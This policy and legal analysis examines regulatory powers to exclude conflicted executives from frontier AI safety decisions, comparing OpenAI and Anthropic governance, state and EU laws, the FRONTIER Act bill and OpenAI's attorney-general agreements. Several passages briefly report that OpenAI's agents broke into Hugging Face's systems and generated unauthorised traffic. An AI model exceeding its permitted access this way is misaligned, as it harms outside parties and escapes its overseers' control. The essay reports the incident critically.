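# Regulatory powers to compel AI developers to remove conflicted personnel from safety decisions

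## The power and the problem it addresses

A regulator with the power to remove conflicted personnel could order an AI developer to exclude someone from a safety decision, or remove them from a safety post, because of a conflict of interest. The power would apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models (each law sets its own threshold of computing power, revenue or spending). A safety decision is a decision about whether and how to train, test, use internally, release, restrict or withdraw a model, given the harm it could do. Regulators in several other industries, including banking, already hold such powers, but the place of these powers in AI law is unsettled.

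### Who makes safety decisions, and what they stand to gain

At OpenAI, one person makes the final decision below board level. Under the April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, staff test a new model and report on its capabilities and safeguards. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. That person also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair, and may decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, written to meet Californian and European rules, still refers readers to this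 arrangement. Some of it may change, because OpenAI was redrafting the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the redrafting followed a break-in by OpenAI's agents into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who implements the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what development or deployment follows from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, normally learn of the decision afterwards. The company needs their explicit approval only where its case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the dangers that rivals' models already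 pose.

People in and around these posts often own part of the company. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, whose work feeds directly into release decisions, it offered a base salary of $550,000 plus equity (SiliconANGLE, 2025). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* puts Anthropic's expected valuation as a listed company at $1.5 trillion, so a 0.001% stake would be worth $15 million. In its filing for the listing, Anthropic warns investors that its corporate setup could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests and lower the value of its shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. That warning applies equally to any employee who holds shares and has a say in a release.

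Delay is expensive for the companies too. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and argues that capital on this scale is a bet on speed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. An executive who believes that has a reason to ship quickly even if they own no shares.

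### Financial conflicts and role conflicts

A financial conflict is a personal financial interest that a decision could affect, such as equity or a bonus tied to a launch. A role conflict arises when one person has two duties that clash, such as meeting a launch date and judging whether the launch is safe. The two often occur together but need different remedies, since selling the shares ends a financial conflict but not a role conflict.

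One post at OpenAI shows how a role conflict can arise for respectable reasons. In July 2026, after its safety lead Johannes Heidecke left, the company placed its safety department under Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety. Chief research officer Mark Chen said this would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's report *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. That is a real benefit, but it also makes one executive responsible for both research progress and the checks on it. Nothing suggests that Glaese has favoured research. In August she told reporters that teams would be unable to proceed with their work while training runs were brought up to stricter requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. A regulator would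 have to decide whether combining these duties is objectionable in itself or only when it visibly affects a decision.

An authority would first have to find out who does what at a developer, because it will struggle to order someone removed from a safety decision if it cannot establish whether that person's team exists. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

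In a hypothetical case, the head of research at a frontier developer chairs its five-member release committee. This person holds $20 million of company equity and is due a $300,000 bonus if the model ships this quarter.

The bonus rewards only shipping on time. The equity gives the chair some reason to be careful, since a disaster could destroy it. Suppose the model has a probability *p* of causing a disaster that wipes out the company's value, and that waiting a quarter would remove this risk without otherwise moving the share price. Shipping now is then worth $300,000 minus *p* × $20 million to the chair, which is a gain as long as *p* is below 1.5%. The severe harms in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. A 1% chance of $1 billion of damage is an expected loss of $10 million, nearly all of it to other people,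 but at 1% the chair still has an expected gain of $100,000 from shipping now. If a timely launch would also lift the share price by 1%, the chair's break-even probability rises to about 2.5%.

These numbers are illustrative. Real people also care about their reputations and whether anyone gets hurt, so the sum measures a pressure on the chair but does not predict what the chair will do. The role conflict would remain even if the sum were zero, because a head of research with no shares or bonus would still have to explain why a model was late.

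### The ladder of interventions

There are five broad ways to deal with someone in the chair's position, in rising order of severity.

| Intervention | Meaning | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The person declares the interest and goes on deciding | The chair reports the equity and the bonus, then votes |
| Recusal | The person stays out of a particular decision and keeps the post | The other four members decide on this model |
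| Reassignment | The company moves the person out of a safety role but keeps the person employed | The chair leaves the committee and goes on running research |
| Removal | The company ends the person's tenure in an office or post | The chair loses the post of head of research, and the committee seat with it |
| Prohibition order | The regulator bars the person from certain roles across the whole industry | No frontier developer may put the former chair on a release committee |

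Disclosure does not change the chair's incentives. It helps only if the other four members act on the information, and they may do little if they hold large stakes themselves. Recusal works well for the bonus, which depends on one launch, but poorly for the equity. Almost any major release could move the share price, so the chair would have to recuse repeatedly, and the company might as well reassign them and appoint someone who can attend. A prohibition order seems disproportionate for an ordinary conflict, which ends when the person sells the shares or changes jobs. It makes more sense for someone who hid a conflict or defied an earlier order.

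The idea of a ladder comes from supervision more generally. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe bank supervisors who start with a question, then issue a warning, then an order, and every bank knows the next step in advance. They argue that the mild steps work only if the severe ones are credible, citing Credit Suisse as a cautionary example. The Swiss supervisor had broad powers, used many of them and voiced concerns for years, but it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. One example cannot show that earlier use would have saved the bank, but it does suggest that a regulator would get more from disclosure if it could follow up with an order.

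### Powers over people, powers over models and duties on companies

At the top of that banking ladder, a supervisor can freeze a product, block a dividend or require more capital. Those measures act on the institution and its business, and most proposals for AI would do the same. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers a supervisory authority that could identify and sanction breaches of safety standards, and licences for deploying frontier models and perhaps for developing them. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an outside supervisor who can halt training runs above a set amount of computing power, releases above a set capability level, and autonomous agents operating outside a closed test environment. These are all powers over models, so a supervisor could use them to stop the invented company's launch without considering who chaired the committee.

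A power to remove conflicted people from a safety decision still leaves the company to decide whether to release the model. If the regulator excludes the chair of a five-member committee, the other four may approve the same model the next morning. The power appeals to regulators because it requires much less proof than blocking the model. To block it, the regulator must show, or at least have good grounds to suspect, that the model is dangerous, which is a hard technical question on which the company knows far more. The chair's share records and bonus letter are enough to justify an exclusion. A regulator with few engineers might therefore find this power easier to use, though it gives no assurance that the models the company releases are safe.

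Under a duty to manage conflicts, the company writes the rules and chooses who steps aside. If the duty is a legal one, the regulator can penalise the company for a bad system but cannot name the person who must step aside. Companies also adopt such rules voluntarily. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* excludes outside reviewers of its risk reports if they, or anyone above them in their own organisation's reporting chain, have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there. The provisions on risk reports and governance contain no matching test for the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the decision. They do include a narrower safeguard, which requires that at least one board member receive an employee's report of a breach if it concerns the officer's own conduct.

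Anthropic's trust comes closer to a private power over personnel. Its trustees have no financial stake and can elect and remove directors who make up a majority of the board, but they cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. thezvi reads the filing as also allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Stock exchange rules on independence have gaps as well. Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic is exempt from a Nasdaq requirement for an independent nominating and governance committee, and KSL reports that it is using the exemption to seat its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the committee.

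Some conflicts of interest belong to the company as a whole, so ordering it to replace an individual would not remove them. For example, in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute accepts that many people in the large laboratories sincerely hold their views on safety, but worries that strict rules would protect those laboratories from cheaper competitors.

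### The main argument for the power, and the main argument against it

The argument for the power is that a person's judgment about danger should not depend on what they gain from it. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on a release going ahead should challenge it before the decision is made. They point to Enron, which paid its auditor Arthur Andersen millions before both firms collapsed, and to the Boeing 737 MAX, where the regulator let the manufacturer check its own aircraft and two crashes killed 346 people. These are illustrations involving whole organisations, so they are weak evidence that replacing one person would have changed the result. Anthropic's rule for outside reviewers is perhaps stronger support. The company evidently thinks a financial stake could distort a reviewer's opinion of its risk reports, and it is hard to see why the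 same stake would matter less in the person who acts on those reports.

The argument against removing conflicted people is that they are often the most expert. A head of research probably knows better than anyone else on the committee what the model can do and which test results to distrust. Disinterested experts are scarce. Anthropic wants reviewers with significant experience of testing for dangerous capabilities, but concedes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for the kind of review it has in mind. Even OpenAI's own engineers, who saw some unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May 2026, did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. A replacement who knew the systems less well would probably not have understood it sooner.

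Much of the disagreement depends on whether a company can use conflicted people's knowledge without letting them influence the decision. If it can, the hypothetical chair briefs the other four members, answers their questions and leaves before the vote, and the committee loses very little expertise. Evidence on exclusion in other fields is relevant to how well this works, but AI presents an obvious difficulty. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a finding that a model has crossed a danger threshold rests partly on "holistic judgment" of all the available evidence, so whoever selects and explains that evidence has already made part of the decision. Even if the four members vote without the chair, they might still see the model largely as the chair described it.

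## Conflict rules in current AI laws and bills

None of the AI laws and bills discussed here expressly lets a regulator exclude a named employee from a developer's safety decision. Their conflict-of-interest rules mostly bind the independent bodies that audit or assess developers. The main exception is a voluntary European code, which encourages companies to keep at least one safety executive out of research and product work. A few other provisions could affect a decision-maker indirectly, mainly by making a company's own recusal rules enforceable.

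### State laws

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices and its use of outside evaluators, but SB 53 sets no conflict-of-interest rule for the evaluators or for the executives who decide on releases. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't empower any state body to rearrange a company's management.

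The duty to follow the framework could still affect personnel. Suppose the company in the hypothetical case publishes a framework under which anyone with a launch bonus must leave before a release vote. If the chair votes anyway while the $300,000 bonus is outstanding, the company has broken SB 53 and the attorney general can seek a penalty. But the company chose that rule and can drop it if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A cautious legal department might well prefer a vague framework to a strict one.

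New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows much the same pattern of published frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties. It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. New York's banking law provides for the removal of bank officers, but the RAISE Act does not extend that power to AI developers.

Two other Californian measures cover the people who evaluate a developer's work but do not cover the developer's own release committee. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and allowed the attorney general to revoke the designation of any body that lost its independence from the AI industry. The 2025 version of AB 1405 provided for a state register of AI auditors.

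### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator more power over the company. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. Those experts must be independent of AI providers, the act's term for companies that put models on the market, but this conflict rule does not cover the providers' own staff.

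Article 93 sets out what the Commission may request of a provider:

- appropriate measures to comply with certain of its legal duties;
- measures to mitigate a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern;
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

In practice, a request is close to a binding order, because a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

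The Commission could try to argue that a recusal is a mitigation measure. Article 55 obliges providers of the riskiest models to mitigate systemic risks "including their sources". If an evaluation showed that a release committee kept discounting bad test results, and that its chair's bonus depended on each launch, the Commission might call the committee's composition a source of the risk. This reading seems strained. The Commission would first need a serious concern about the model, and by then it could restrict the model directly.

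The Commission could more plausibly secure a removal with the company's consent. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers commitments to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. A company that wanted to avoid a restriction might offer to remove the chair from the committee, and the Commission could then hold it to that offer without settling whether it had the power to demand the removal.

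The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, comes closer to regulating developers' own staff. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The code's safety and security chapter separates owning a risk from monitoring how the company handles it. The executives who run research or product development can own the risk. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, should support and monitor the company's risk processes, and must not also be responsible for research or product development. A company that divides the work this way and assigns oversight and assurance as the code describes is presumed to have met the code's requirement on responsibilities.

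That is a limited role-conflict rule. The head of research could still chair the hypothetical release committee as an owner of the risk if someone else did the monitoring. OpenAI's decision to put research and safety under one vice president would fit the presumption only if another executive were the monitor. A company without the presumption could still try to show that it had met the requirement another way.

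The code is looser on financial conflicts. Signatories undertake to promote a healthy risk culture, and one listed sign of this is that staff who assess and mitigate systemic risk have incentives and enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking. A launch bonus for a safety assessor would be hard to reconcile with that. But the code does not define a disqualifying interest or require anyone to step aside, so the Commission would have to rely on a general standard about culture to challenge one person's pay.

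### How the FRONTIER Act treats evaluators and executives

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains far more detailed conflict rules than SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but it is only a bill. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 as H.R. 9925, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

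The bill covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on bigger ones. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

Each large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own framework. It cannot hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it cannot make the auditor's pay depend on the findings. The audit report must describe any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it. An audit firm that owns shares in the developer is therefore disqualified, but if only an employee of the firm owns shares, the report apparently just has to disclose them.

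A very large developer must also retain an independent verification organization, a private evaluator with a federal licence. This organization judges whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards are good enough, while the auditor checks whether the developer follows the framework.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license only evaluators that had demonstrated their independence from the AI industry. Evaluators would have to report their funding sources and audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. The lead assessor would certify in every report that the evaluator was free of conflicts, and any subcontractor would have to meet the same conflict rules. If a material change compromised an evaluator's independence, the Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, would report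 annually on the evaluators' independence.

The developer still chooses and pays its licensed evaluator, which creates a conflict of interest. The bill bans payment by results for annual auditors but not for licensed evaluators, although the Under Secretary could add such a ban by regulation. An evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer has a reason to please that developer, even if it owns no shares. If the government assigned evaluators, this incentive would be weaker because a developer could not replace an evaluator it found too strict.

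Almost no comparable rules cover the developer's own decision-makers. The nearest provision requires the annual auditor to assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementing the framework. California's legislature used nearly the same phrase in SB 1047, the safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. An auditor applying the provision would check whether the head of safety had a budget, access to test results and the authority to delay a launch, rather than whether they had a conflict of interest. Someone could have all three and also hold $20 million of equity in the company. A thorough auditor might mention the equity, but the bill does not make it a defect.

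The bill's registration rules would not require disclosure of that equity either. A privately held developer would have to name owners of 5% or more, and a publicly traded one only owners of 50% or more. Based on KSL's figure for Anthropic's valuation, a 5% stake is worth $75 billion, several thousand times the hypothetical chair's $20 million.

This bill fits the provisional finding that these rules bind evaluators far more than decision-makers. One reason is that an evaluator sells its opinion, which is worth less if the evaluator has a conflict, whereas companies deliberately give executives shares so that they will care about the share price. Another is that a regulator can discipline an evaluator through its licence without interfering in anyone's employment contract. The drawback is that an independent evaluator may still report to a committee whose members all own stock in the company.

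### What would happen to a recommended recusal

A licensed evaluator's assessment would cover the developer's "governance policies and practices", and the evaluator would have to recommend any corrective action the company needed to take. The evaluator could therefore recommend a recusal rule, which is a governance policy, or keeping the chair out of a vote, which is a governance practice.

However, it would have to justify the recommendation in terms of risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, corrective actions are those necessary to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The chair's bonus letter proves a conflict, but not that the model's risks will outweigh its benefits unless the chair is excluded from the decision. The procedure therefore requires the technical arguments about the model that a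 direct power of exclusion would avoid.

If the evaluator makes the case anyway and recommends that the chair sit out the next release decision, the procedure would be as follows.

1. On day 0, the evaluator sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time.
2. By day 14, the company describes in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendation. In this example it replies that the chair will disclose the bonus and then vote.
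3. By day 21, the evaluator gives a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate. Here it concludes that disclosure is not enough.
4. By day 30, the company sends the Under Secretary a report that includes the main findings and the evaluator's opinion.

The Under Secretary could then order another assessment to check whether the company had made the correction, but the company would never have to keep the chair out of the vote. The bill's penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately, applies to failures such as denying access, missing a report or misrepresenting something material. Openly declining the advice does not appear among them. The company would not have to delay the launch either, because it does not need the evaluator's approval to release. The committee could vote on day 10, with the chair present, and send its reply on day 14.

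The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment within 30 days, and the publicity might put some pressure on it. It could redact personal details where publishing them would be a clearly unwarranted invasion of privacy, so the public might learn that the evaluator wanted someone recused but not who.

Evaluators would have a reason to recommend recusals, because having a recommendation on record helps protect their licences. The Under Secretary must revoke an evaluator's licence if the models it verified fail to reach acceptable levels of mitigation. An exception applies if the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and the failure occurred because the developer ignored them. Evaluators might therefore recommend personnel changes quite freely, which could lead companies to take each recommendation less seriously.

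### Whether a general corrective power reaches a named person

Together, several phrases in the July bill might support a regulation that makes some of these recommended corrections compulsory. One provision refers to "corrective action obligations". Another requires licence applicants to submit a procedure for "prescribing" corrective action, which is a stronger word than "recommending". The Under Secretary must also make regulations on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license".

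The case against this reading is stronger. The phrase about mandatory corrective action appears in a list of rules for licensing evaluators, so it more naturally refers to an evaluator that must correct its own problems or lose its licence. The provisions that deal directly with developers call the corrections "recommended" and set no penalty for refusing them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July version, from Rep. Trahan's office, describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority as "narrow". Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed the licensed-evaluator model, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more tools for making companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. It probably would not have made this a priority if it thought the bill already provided those tools.

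Congress could remove this difficulty by letting the Under Secretary order corrective action directly. It would then matter whether an order to correct a company's governance could name the person to exclude. Arguably it could, because a power to correct a defect ought to include whatever is needed to correct it, and if the defect is that a conflicted person is making the decision, the obvious remedy is to exclude that person. The regulator could also exclude the chair without naming anyone, by ordering that nobody with a launch bonus may vote on a launch.

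However, legislatures tend to be explicit when they want regulators to have power over individuals. American bank regulators can order a bank to correct unsafe practices, but a separate provision, with its own grounds and hearing, governs the removal of a bank's officers. EU law likewise expressly empowers the European Central Bank to remove members of a bank's management body. These provisions would be largely redundant if a general power to correct already covered removal. Congress even specified in the statute that a corrective order can require a bank to hire qualified officers.

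Two further points favour a narrow reading in the United States. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, so the Under Secretary could not rely on a broad reading of his or her own powers. Also, only the company takes part in the House bill's evaluation procedure. The affected employee gets no notice or hearing, so a judge would probably hesitate to find that the procedure includes a power over that employee's job.

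A regulator with a general corrective power could probably order a company to adopt a conflict rule and apply it to everyone, even if the rule kept a particular person out of a particular vote. The power would be a weaker basis for ordering reassignment, because reassignment changes someone's job, and a poor basis for ordering removal or an industry-wide prohibition. If the regulator drafted a "general" rule that only one person could ever break, the company would have good grounds to argue that it was effectively a removal order.

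The July bill provides a firmer route to a similar result than the evaluators' recommendations because, unlike them, it has an express rulemaking power and a duty that a court can enforce behind it. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, including requirements on internal governance practices. A regulation could require every framework to bar people with launch bonuses from release decisions. Large developers must comply with their frameworks, and if one did not, the Attorney General could seek penalties and an injunction. A court could then order the company to apply its rule, and the chair would have to leave the vote even though no official had claimed a power over individuals. The regulation would need to define the disqualifying interests in advance, and developers might still argue that it goes beyond a "minimum requirement" for a framework.

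The bill's emergency orders can restrict work on a model "by or with respect to particular persons". They are a poor substitute because they control who may develop, deploy or use the model, and because they are available only when catastrophic risk is imminent.

### State preemption, the November revision and the White House accord

The July version of the bill would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party evaluation or incident reporting. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's frontier safety statute, SB 315, as examples of laws the clause targets. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called the clause controversial in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, and also faulted the bill for giving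 whistleblowers no way to report violations.

A state law on auditors' independence would probably fall within this ban. A state law requiring a developer's own executives to recuse themselves fits none of the three areas, so states could perhaps still enact one if the July version became law. Requiring the developer to publish those executives' conflicts would be riskier, because the developer could argue that this was a disclosure rule about how it manages catastrophic risk.

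Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. On 19 November 2026 she released an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, but the full text was still unreleased ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would also make developers report more safety incidents. Companies that use AI to build its own successors largely without people, known as recursive self-improvement, would have to disclose this and have it audited. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. If the new text includes a power to order corrections, the usefulness of that power against conflicts of interest will depend on whether the text mentions recusal or leaves the regulator to argue that general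 wording covers it.

The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it is enacted first, so its sponsors would probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and some outside groups are already pressing them for stronger powers. Lau and colleagues mention a roadmap from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, that calls for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. That power would also apply to models and would not change the release committee.

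Outside legislation, Donald Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A board committee could sensibly handle executives' conflicts, but the accord gives no regulator the power to require this.

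| Instrument | Legal force | Whose conflicts it regulates | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Nobody's directly | Seek penalties, including for breach of the company's own framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Nobody's directly | Seek penalties |
| EU AI Act, Articles 92 and 93 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Experts whom the Commission appoints | Request compliance, risk mitigation or restriction of a model; make a company's commitments binding |
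| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published July 2025 | Developers' risk staff, through separated roles and suitable incentives | No separate power; the Commission relies on the AI Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Bill | Auditors and licensed evaluators | Revoke evaluators' licences; set minimum requirements for frameworks; seek penalties and injunctions |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed 29 September 2026 | No binding rule | Nothing enforceable |

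## OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware used charity law, not an AI statute, to secure conflict-of-interest rules for OpenAI's directors. Charity law applied because a nonprofit controls OpenAI. The rules restrict who may chair the company's Safety and Security Committee and what its directors may consider in safety decisions. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act contains such restrictions. But the rules do not let either attorney general order a particular person removed from a decision.

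### How charity law gave the states leverage

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. It later added a commercial business, which the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 the company proposed to separate the two, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition of advocates critical of the change. A public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a declared public purpose, would run the business, and the nonprofit would fund good causes.

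State attorneys general supervise charities partly because a charity has no shareholders who could sue its directors for misusing its assets. California's supervision statute also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets there. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) reports that by January 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was asking how OpenAI planned to move assets out of the charity.

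The attorneys general had leverage because either could have contested the transaction in court, and a long lawsuit would have been a serious problem for a company trying to attract investors. OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control and negotiated over the rest. On 27 October 2025, the California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit, in which Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring on certain conditions. Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection" the next day.

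A regulator could not repeat this at most other developers, such as Google and Meta, because no charity controls them. Even at OpenAI, the states have less to bargain with now that the restructuring is complete. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to a change in the for-profit company's mission, but the memorandum gives Bonta no veto.

### The California memorandum, clause by clause

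These are the clauses that bear most directly on conflicts of interest and safety decisions.

| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 8 | On safety and security issues, the for-profit company's directors consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests |
| 9 | The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security |
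| 10 | The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit board, but can observe all the company's board meetings and receives the same information |
| 11 | The committee can require mitigation measures, up to halting a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow |
| 14 | Within a year, at least one other director sits only on the nonprofit board |
| 15 | Most of the company's directors are independent, which means that they are not employees or managers and that the company's board judges them free of compromising interests |
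| 16 | OpenAI has "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, and only independent directors sit on the company's audit, compensation and nominating committees |
| 21 | Directors who sit on both boards take annual training on their duties to each |
| 24 | San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes |

Clause 8 is a strong rule because directors of a public benefit corporation would normally balance the mission against shareholders' interests. However, it restricts the reasons directors may act on, not the interests they may hold. A director with a large shareholding can still vote on a release, provided they disregard the shares when deciding. To prove a breach, Bonta would need evidence of what the director was thinking, whereas under a recusal rule he would need only the share register.

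The clause also covers only directors. If the release committee chair in the hypothetical case worked at OpenAI but was not a director, the chair could consider the $300,000 bonus when voting without breaching the clause. It is less clear how the clause applies to Sam Altman, who is a director but makes the go/no-go decision as chief executive under the *Preparedness Framework*.

The committee's approval right in clause 9 sounds broad, but OpenAI has not published the contract that creates it or the definition of "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell which decisions need approval or whether the right would continue after a share listing. Clause 11 expressly mentions halting releases, but not halting training or internal tests. Halting those probably falls under "mitigation measures", since the committee also oversees model development.

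Clause 10 comes closest to a decision about a named individual. It specifies that Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, will be chair when the restructuring takes effect. It does not protect his position after that, so the nonprofit board could presumably replace him with someone else who does not sit on the company's board.

Clause 10 requires separation only for the chair. When the board formed the safety committee in May 2024, Altman was one of the four directors who led it, according to OpenAI (2024), and he was still a member when OpenAI announced Kolter's appointment. He left that September, when the board made it an oversight committee under Kolter. The memorandum does not expressly stop the nonprofit board from reappointing him. Clause 16 requires independent directors on the audit, compensation and nominating committees, but no clause requires them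 on the safety committee. This gap is strange because clause 8 rests on the assumption that shareholders' interests can distort safety decisions.

The remaining conflict rules are milder. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders cannot tell whether it ever requires recusal. Under Clause 15, the board decides whether its own members are independent. The annual training reminds directors of their conflicting duties but, like disclosure, leaves them on the board. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training.

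Delaware secured largely the same commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice lists the mission-only rule, the committee's power to halt releases, the nonprofit-only chair and a second nonprofit-only director. A clause-by-clause comparison by Not For Private Gain (2026) also finds Delaware versions of the rules on independence, conflict policies and training. Only California requires OpenAI to keep its headquarters in the state. California has a signed agreement that names a court and ends only if both sides consent in writing, while Delaware Attorney General Jennings issued her own statement, conditioned on the commitments.

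### What an attorney general could do about one person

No clause in the California memorandum lets the attorney general recuse, reassign or remove anyone, and the comparison with Delaware's statement shows no such power there either. If Bonta learned of the hypothetical chair's bonus, he could raise it with OpenAI's senior managers, who must be available to meet his office every quarter. He could also urge the Safety and Security Committee to act. The committee might be able to require the chair's recusal as a mitigation measure, because its power to halt a release arguably lets it permit one on condition that a conflicted person stays out of the decision. In that sense, the nonprofit may already have a private power to exclude conflicted people from safety decisions.

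If the committee refused, Bonta would have to persuade a court that the nonprofit had broken the memorandum or that its directors had breached their duties. The memorandum sets no penalties and binds only the attorney general and the nonprofit, not the for-profit company that employs the chair. A court could order the nonprofit to use its powers over the company, including the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, but would need another legal basis to give the company orders directly.

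Under section 5223 of California's Corporations Code, the attorney general can ask a court to remove a nonprofit's director for dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of certain duties, and the court can bar that person from re-election for a period. But the section covers nonprofits incorporated in California, and OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware. California's charity supervision statute does apply to out-of-state charities, but courts normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to questions about who sits on a board.

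Jennings is therefore better placed to challenge a director, but Delaware's provision for courts to remove directors is narrow. Section 225(c) of its General Corporation Law requires either a felony conviction connected with the director's duties or an earlier judgment that the director was disloyal to the corporation. The court must then find that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm. The corporation, or a stockholder acting on its behalf, can apply for removal, but the section does not mention the attorney general. She might instead rely on the courts' general authority over charities, but it is uncertain whether that authority extends to removing an OpenAI director.

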